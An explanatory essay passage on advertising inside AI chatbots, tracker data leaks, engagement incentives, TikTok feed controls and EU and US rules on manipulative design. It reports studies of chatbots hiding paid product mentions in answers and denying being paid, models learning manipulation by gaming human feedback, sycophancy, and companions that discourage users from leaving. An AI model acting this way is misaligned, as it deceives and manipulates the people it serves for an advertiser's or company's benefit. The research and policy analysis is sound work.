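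Amina can discount a recommendation in a labelled box, as she would any other advertisement. If a shop paid to have ChatGPT recommend its shoes in the answer itself, she would take the recommendation as advice. That would be manipulation, because the payment buys influence over her only while she doesn't know about it.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its replies. Their software identified the topic of each conversation, inferred a profile of the user, and picked one of ten products for that topic at random. It then instructed GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 to mention the product subtly in its reply. The researchers told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality. The participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some used a chatbot without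 advertisements, some used one with unlabelled advertisements, and the rest used one that put a "Sponsored" link beneath each reply containing an advertisement.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Did people notice the products? | Between 67 and 88 per cent did in the groups with advertisements, but fewer recognised them as advertising |
| Did people notice the labels? | About half of those who had them did not |
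| Which version did people rate highest? | GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements, including for credibility and helpfulness |
| Did it influence them? | More people than average in that group described being influenced, and they felt more positive about the products |

One participant noticed that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed it did so because they were popular. Another reported asking the chatbot whether it was paid to advertise and being told it wasn't. Only three or four people clicked on a label, while about 18 asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to stop. Tang and colleagues reasonably conclude that users should be able to control advertising through the conversation itself.

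Some participants mistook the links to advertisers for sources, which may have made the replies seem better researched and may partly explain the preference for unlabelled advertisements. In a separate test, GPT-4o gave the version with advertisements lower marks in every category. The advertisements also appeared in people's own work. One participant, apparently a teacher, got a cover letter with a line about designing classroom materials in Canva, an advertised product.

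The experiment is better evidence that people overlook such advertising than that they buy because of it. The group with the strongest effects had only 31 people, and the researchers judged influence from participants' comments, some of which concerned ordinary advice. Nobody had to spend money, and only seven people in the whole study clicked on any link in a reply. Every group that saw advertisements saw personalised ones, so the results can't show whether the profiles made the advertisements more effective. On the other hand, the chatbot promoted a product whenever it was remotely relevant, nearly eight times per conversation, and a company that did this once a week would be much harder to catch.

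No company in Zoltan's comparison admits to selling undisclosed recommendations. But Google already puts some advertisements inside its AI answers, and OpenAI plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. As advertisements come to look more like conversation, people will have to rely more on labels to recognize them, and half the people in this experiment missed the labels.

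### Trackers on chatbot websites

An assistant without advertisements can still send data to advertising companies. Researchers at IMDEA Networks, a Spanish institute, tested nine services, including Claude and Perplexity, in May 2026. All nine contacted at least one advertising or tracking company, as Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps passed on conversation links, conversation titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier for the user. Refusing non-essential cookies left 80.8 per cent of the outside services active.

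The researchers counted tools owned by Google, Microsoft and Meta as outside services even on those companies' own assistants, which makes "all nine" slightly less surprising. They ran each test only once, though pilot runs had given consistent results.

Many of these leaks may be accidental. A chatbot typically gives each conversation a title and uses it as the web page's title, which ordinary analytics code collects. If Amina asks about running with low iron, the title alone could reveal a health problem. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), another study of chatbot websites, traces many leaks to this kind of routine collection. It also found many services leaking users' registration email addresses, which can link a sensitive title to a named person.

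The seriousness of a leaked chat link depends on who can open it. In *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, IMDEA Networks warned that Grok and Perplexity had sent trackers links with weak access controls, which might let anyone with a link read the chat. The blogger ndurner objects in *LeakyLM* that the evidence on ChatGPT and Claude is much narrower, covering titles, links and identifiers but not access to the conversations. The IMDEA researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence of trackers reading anyone's chats.

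### Will advertising recreate social media's incentives?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that AI companies were likely to repeat social media's mistakes. They predicted that selling advertising would give AI companies the same reasons social media companies have to collect data and hold people's attention. They added that users would find it harder to leave over time, because a rival's assistant would start with no information about them. This would make it easier for a company to treat its users worse without losing them.

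The argument has held up well on data collection. OpenAI started by matching advertisements to conversations and chat histories, and added customer lists, purchase tracking and campaigns that optimise for sales within about six months. Its advertising reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days. Both executives in charge of monetisation used to work at Meta, according to Williamson's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*.

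It is less clear that advertising will make assistants compete for people's time. Instagram can show more advertisements the longer someone stays, whatever they are watching, whereas an extra hour discussing poetry with ChatGPT offers few chances to advertise a relevant product. OpenAI says that about 20 per cent of its users show "commercial intent", as EMARKETER reports in *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. The company may therefore gain more from getting people to ask about purchases than from keeping them talking, an incentive closer to a search engine's than a social media feed's. This could still distort an assistant's answers, for example by making it quicker to suggest a product than a free alternative.

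Computing costs also make idle conversation less attractive to the company. The profit from one more message is roughly

profit = s × c × b − k

where s is the chance that an advertisement appears, c the chance that the user clicks on it, b the price of a click and k the cost of computing the answer. Suppose a click costs $4, 1 per cent of advertisements get one, and an answer costs 1 cent to compute. If one message in five carries an advertisement, the average message earns 0.8 cents and loses the company 0.2 cents. A message about shoes that always carries one earns 4 cents and makes a profit of 3. But if the computing cost fell to 0.2 cents, the average message would make money too, and the company would have a reason to prolong every conversation.

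These numbers are invented, but the real totals suggest that advertising is still far from paying for casual use. OpenAI spent an estimated $9 billion or more on computing in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. That is about $11 for each of its 800 million weekly users, though some of the spending served businesses or went into building new models. Advertising at $1 billion a year brings in less than a dollar per weekly user. By comparison, Meta earns about $17 per daily user in three months.

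OpenAI also has customers other than advertisers. Its total revenue was $20 billion in 2025 and had been roughly tripling every year, so advertising probably made up less than a twentieth of its revenue in 2026. A firm that pays for software to review contracts wants the work finished and gains nothing from a longer chat. However, only about 35 million people, or 4 per cent of weekly users, reportedly had a Plus or Pro subscription in 2025, and advertising is the obvious way to earn money from the rest. Subscriptions also give OpenAI a reason to flatter people, since a user who feels attached to an assistant is more likely to renew.

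In Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), Schneier and Sanders accept that trust could be a selling point and argue that companies will need it to keep people paying for premium plans. OpenAI says that it doesn't optimise for time spent, and its executives tell advertisers that users' experience comes before advertisers' returns, according to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* People who dislike the advertisements can avoid them by paying, accepting lower limits on a free plan, or switching to Claude.

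Concern for its reputation will probably do more to stop a company from promoting products secretly than from showing more advertisements. A company caught hiding promotions in its answers could lose subscribers and business customers who are worth far more to it than the advertisers. But in March 2026 OpenAI reported that visible advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust, which fits how little Facebook's users minded them. Users might also not complain about hidden promotions until somebody exposed them, judging by the participants who preferred unlabelled advertisements.

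The argument is strongest for companies that already depend on advertising, such as Meta and Google, which gets 80 to 90 per cent of its revenue from it according to Schneier and Sanders. The $1 billion headline figure isn't enough to tell whether the argument applies to OpenAI. It would be more useful to know what share of OpenAI's consumer revenue comes from advertising, and whether a typical free user brings in more than she costs. The most informative figure would be how much advertising revenue rises when the same people send more messages without buying more. OpenAI will have much the same incentive as Facebook to pursue users' attention if that revenue rises by more than the cost of answering the extra messages, but little financial reason to do so if it hardly rises.

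## Rules and designs meant to limit the influence

Laws and design choices can limit how much a company's software influences its users, whatever advertising does to the company's incentives. They can restrict what the company knows about users, let users overrule its predictions, change what the software optimises, or remove features that keep users from leaving. Lawmakers wrote most of the current rules with social media feeds in mind, and much of the evidence comes from the European Union.

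### Limits on data and memory

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as it needs it. The Digital Markets Act stops the largest platforms from combining a user's personal data across their services without consent.

How much such limits worsen a service depends on how much data they remove. The German news readers would hardly have noticed a limit on storage, whereas Alibaba's customers got a much worse homepage without any personal data. A rule against using anybody's viewing history to guess who is looking for a job would protect Leila even from inferences based on her colleagues' data, which she couldn't prevent by refusing to share her own.

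On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a broad rewrite of EU consumer law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban advertisements targeted by profiling if the seller is reasonably certain that the user is a minor, or if the targeting uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Sellers wouldn't have to collect extra data to identify minors, so a company that doesn't know its users' ages could still target minors. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which might have covered the shoe advertisement held back until Sunday evening, but the proposed article on targeting doesn't include that ban.

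Where an AI assistant stores its memory also matters. If Amina's assistant keeps its notes on her phone, the company can't easily mine them for advertising. But the notes still have to go into the model's prompt to personalise an answer, which can make the model more sycophantic. Deleting the notes protects her from both risks, if she also deletes the chats they came from.

### A feed without profiling

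The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. On Instagram this version can show the newest posts from accounts the user follows, and on TikTok it can show videos that are popular in the user's area.

The right to a feed without profiling removes the probabilities estimated for the individual user from the ranking formula. It doesn't change the weights, so the feed can still favour whatever provokes most people into replying. Such a feed also suits users less well, and the 88 TikTok users enjoyed the app less during the week when their feeds were less personalised.

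They also used the app less, which gives companies a reason to make the option hard to keep. Meta's apps returned Dutch users to the profiled feed each time they reopened the app, until an Amsterdam court ordered the company in October 2025 to let them stay on the feed without profiling once they had chosen it. The right also applies only to the feed as a whole, so Amina can't use it to keep the marathon videos and lose only the ones about fasting.

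### How far users can correct TikTok's feed

To remove one topic from her feed, a user has to signal to the algorithm that she has lost interest. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using automated accounts on simulated Android phones. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

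The researchers then copied each account by recording the data the app had sent to TikTok and replaying it from new accounts. When they tested this method, the copies' feeds contained about as much of the topic as the original's. They could then use each copy differently, which showed how each kind of behaviour affected a feed with the same history.

In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last share was not statistically different from that in a feed that had never been personalised. These accounts had watched each video before rejecting it, so the button evidently outweighed the watching. In 15 further runs, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five. Users can easily miss it, because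 TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press.

After another 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than one that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Share of feed after first 200 videos | Share without personalisation | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
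|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault. The accounts had started watching every video on the topic again, and someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the feed to notice. For someone trying to give up betting, though, a weak evening could undo a preference she had stated many times. A block that stayed until she removed it, with a day's delay, would suit her better. (TikTok has keyword filters, which the audit didn't test.)

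Real users may have less success than these accounts, which had no other interests and always pressed the button. Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, reports that TikTok can keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user marks one "Not interested". Kaplan and colleagues see no contradiction, because a reduction can be statistically significant and still fall short of what users expect.

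### Ranking by something other than engagement

A platform could instead change what its ranking rewards. One option is to add a prediction of what the user would say in a survey:

score = predicted minutes + λ × P(user says she wants more like this)

λ is the number of minutes of viewing the company would give up for a guaranteed "yes". Suppose Amina would spend three minutes on a quarrel about running shoes, with a 20 per cent chance of wanting more like it, and two minutes on a training article, with a 70 per cent chance. The article ranks higher if λ is above 2, and the company loses a minute of her viewing time by showing it instead. Few people answer surveys, so the software has to predict most answers from behaviour. The measure therefore improves how personal data is used but doesn't reduce the need for it.

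Facebook tried something similar in 2020. It asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and gave less prominence to posts it expected people to call bad. The New York Times reported that November that the change led people to open the app less often, and that Facebook adopted a weaker version that avoided this drop.

Another option is to penalise preference shifts, as Carroll and colleagues did in simulation:

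objective = expected clicks − β × preference shift

In the earlier example of mild and extreme posts, extreme posts earned 8.5 clicks over ten rounds and mild ones earned 6. If a lasting change in the user's tastes counts as a shift of 1, the system chooses mild posts once the penalty weight β is above 2.5. The company then gets 29 per cent fewer clicks. The same penalty would stop a music service from introducing a listener to jazz, unless somebody decided that such a change was welcome. A company would also have to estimate what the user would have wanted without its influence, which is far harder than counting clicks.

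### The addictive-design cases

Companies have little reason to accept such losses voluntarily, and the European Commission is trying to use the DSA to force them to. In July 2026 it preliminarily found Meta in breach of the act over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission called for Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommender less engagement-oriented (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

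The Commission had reached a similar preliminary finding on TikTok in February, which TikTok called "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Meta also disputed the finding against it, saying the Commission had ignored steps the company took to protect teenagers. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, that would be up to about $15.5 billion, based on its annualized revenue from the third quarter of 2026. The Commission appears not to have issued a final decision against either company by early December.

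The Commission considers Meta's time-management tools ineffective partly because users can easily dismiss them. This fits the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which limits that took a day to change reduced use. It is less clear that the DSA lets the Commission prescribe designs in such detail. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and its strategic and symbolic side more informative.

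On 6 November the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's feed keeps recommending videos about subjects such as sadness or body image to people who have watched a few. Each video may be harmless by itself and comply with TikTok's rules. TikTok says it uses "dispersion" software to break up such runs. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, objects that TikTok supports its assessment of the remaining risk with figures on the rule-breaking videos it removed, although dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules. TikTok also reports how many people use its feed controls, but not whether the controls work.

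### The safeguard TikTok withheld

TikTok has run an experiment that could supply better evidence. *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (Bloomberg, 2026) describes a confidential company document from March 2023. By early 2022 TikTok had introduced a version of its algorithm that broke up runs of potentially harmful videos, but withheld it from a control group of 10 per cent of US users, about 15 million people. The document reviews the account of one of them, a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide within a month of being randomly assigned to the group.

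It shows that TikTok deliberately withheld the safeguard and that the group included at least one minor. It describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact on" daily users and other core metrics. The reviewers analysed 7,563 videos from the boy's last two weeks. They found that 73 per cent shared themes such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness or heartbreak without breaking TikTok's rules, and almost 10 per cent broke them.

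The document doesn't show that the videos caused his death, or how different his feed would have been with the safeguard. He had also searched for songs about loneliness, which the reviewers thought had probably prompted some of the recommendations. Bloomberg reports no results from the experiment, so we can't tell whether the safer algorithm worked or whether it reduced use of the app. The control group isn't evidence that TikTok rejected the safer version for profit, since 90 per cent of users already had it. TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was a routine way to check whether safety changes were working.

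Companies need control groups to find out whether a safeguard works, but this one was much larger than necessary. If half of users open the app on a given day, TikTok could measure a change in that share to within about 0.03 percentage points with 15 million people in the control group, and to within about 0.08 with 1.5 million. The reviewers recommended shrinking the group to less than 1 per cent and keeping people in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. A former safety employee told Bloomberg that the test should also have excluded minors and suicide videos.

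Two US senators gave TikTok until 1 September to answer questions about an experiment, according to *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026). The experiment's results would be valuable whatever they showed, because they could reveal how much exposure the safeguard prevented and how many daily users TikTok lost because of it.

### An off switch for compulsive features

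The DSA cases depend on proving that each company handled its risks badly, whereas the Digital Fairness Act would impose a general duty. Domínguez de Olazábal explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off.

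The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could apply to time spent scrolling even when the user buys nothing. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this treatment as a clarification of existing law.

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt their businesses and users' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that leave users to protect themselves. Among people who told the Commission's consultation that they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred to opt in to such features. That group was already likely to favour change,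 but its concern about defaults is sound. The order of a list affected which wallet the MIT students chose, so probably far fewer people will turn the features off than would leave them off if that were the default.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal, and companies would then have 12 months to comply.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Its main ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

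1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but it doesn't require a deceptive technique.

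A company can't escape the second condition just by showing that nobody intended the distortion, because an effect is enough. The Commission's guidelines also note that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training by gaming human feedback, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments did.

Ordinary personalised persuasion doesn't meet the conditions. The Act's preamble says that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and an assistant that changes someone's mind about a policy with true arguments leaves her better informed. Whether harder cases meet the conditions depends mostly on the harm.

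| Case | Manipulative or deceptive technique | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled shoe advertisement | No | No |
| Same advertisement, held back until she feels worst | Arguably | Unlikely from one pair of shoes |
| Companion that hints at one more thing to say | Arguably | Unlikely in one evening, possible over months |
| Therapy chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user's drug use | Probably | Likely |

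Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so the Act could cover an AI companion that keeps someone awake every night. But a regulator would have to show that the companion caused the harm, and the experiments on leaving social media suggest how hard that is. The Act therefore works best against severe, traceable harm and does little about an assistant that takes a few pounds or half an hour from each user.

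### Rules for companions and promises by developers

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would set a lower threshold for minors. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The rule would cover general chatbots as well as companion apps.

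Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is one model, but its participants were adults. Giving teenagers a chatbot to find out whether it makes them dependent would raise some of the same objections as TikTok's control group.

American states have mostly relied on disclosure and crisis procedures. New York requires companion apps to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California has similar requirements and also requires a reminder every three hours for minors to take a break. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version of the California bill that would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged. That provision would have more closely addressed the problem De Freitas and colleagues found,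 since their participants knew they were talking to an AI and still stayed when it tried to keep them from leaving.

Members of Congress disagree over whether to regulate design at all. In June 2026, the House passed a child safety bill that includes rules for chatbots. Because of concerns about free speech, it had dropped a requirement that technology companies take reasonable care against harms such as compulsive use. Carville reports that a Senate committee approved a bill with that requirement in August.

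Developers have also made their own commitments. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has listed human agency among its values since October 2026. This could cover an assistant that makes someone dependent without causing the significant harm that the AI Act's prohibition requires. But OpenAI decides how to apply this value and can change it, as it changed its plan to rank advertisements by relevance alone. Its promise to test for sycophancy before each release is more specific, and outsiders could more easily hold the company to it if it published the results.

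### Applying the measures to conversations

An off switch works for features a company can separate from the rest of an assistant, such as unprompted messages or a suggested next question after every answer, but not for flattery, which is part of how the model words its answers. A right to an assistant without profiling would also achieve less than a right to a feed without profiling. Turning off memory removes what Amina said last month, but not the reasons she gives in the current conversation. In the large political experiments, AI without any personal data was also almost as persuasive as AI that had it.

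Users can correct an assistant more precisely than a feed. Amina can tell the assistant never to suggest skipping meals, even if she asks for a quick way to lose weight before a race. The assistant then has to decide whether a later request overrides that instruction, which is the relapse problem again. A setting she could change only after a delay would better protect her considered preference.

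Auditors lose the most in the move from feeds to assistants, because Kaplan and colleagues could count the cooking videos in a feed, whereas an assistant writes something new each time. An auditor could still use the same check as a developer by copying an assistant, changing one detail in the copy's memory and comparing the two versions' answers. If the assistant usually agreed with bad ideas 10 per cent of the time, the auditor would need about 370 answers from each version to reliably detect a rise of seven percentage points, the average effect of a user profile in Meta's study of sycophancy. That is feasible for an auditor who knows which detail to change.

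Changes to the objective carry over most directly from social media to AI, because developers already combine several reward signals when they train a model. A regulator could require a company to put less weight on users' immediate approval, or to reward answers that users still consider good advice a month later. The regulator would need access to the training process to check compliance. X has published the weights in its ranking formula, but OpenAI has described its reward signals only in general terms.
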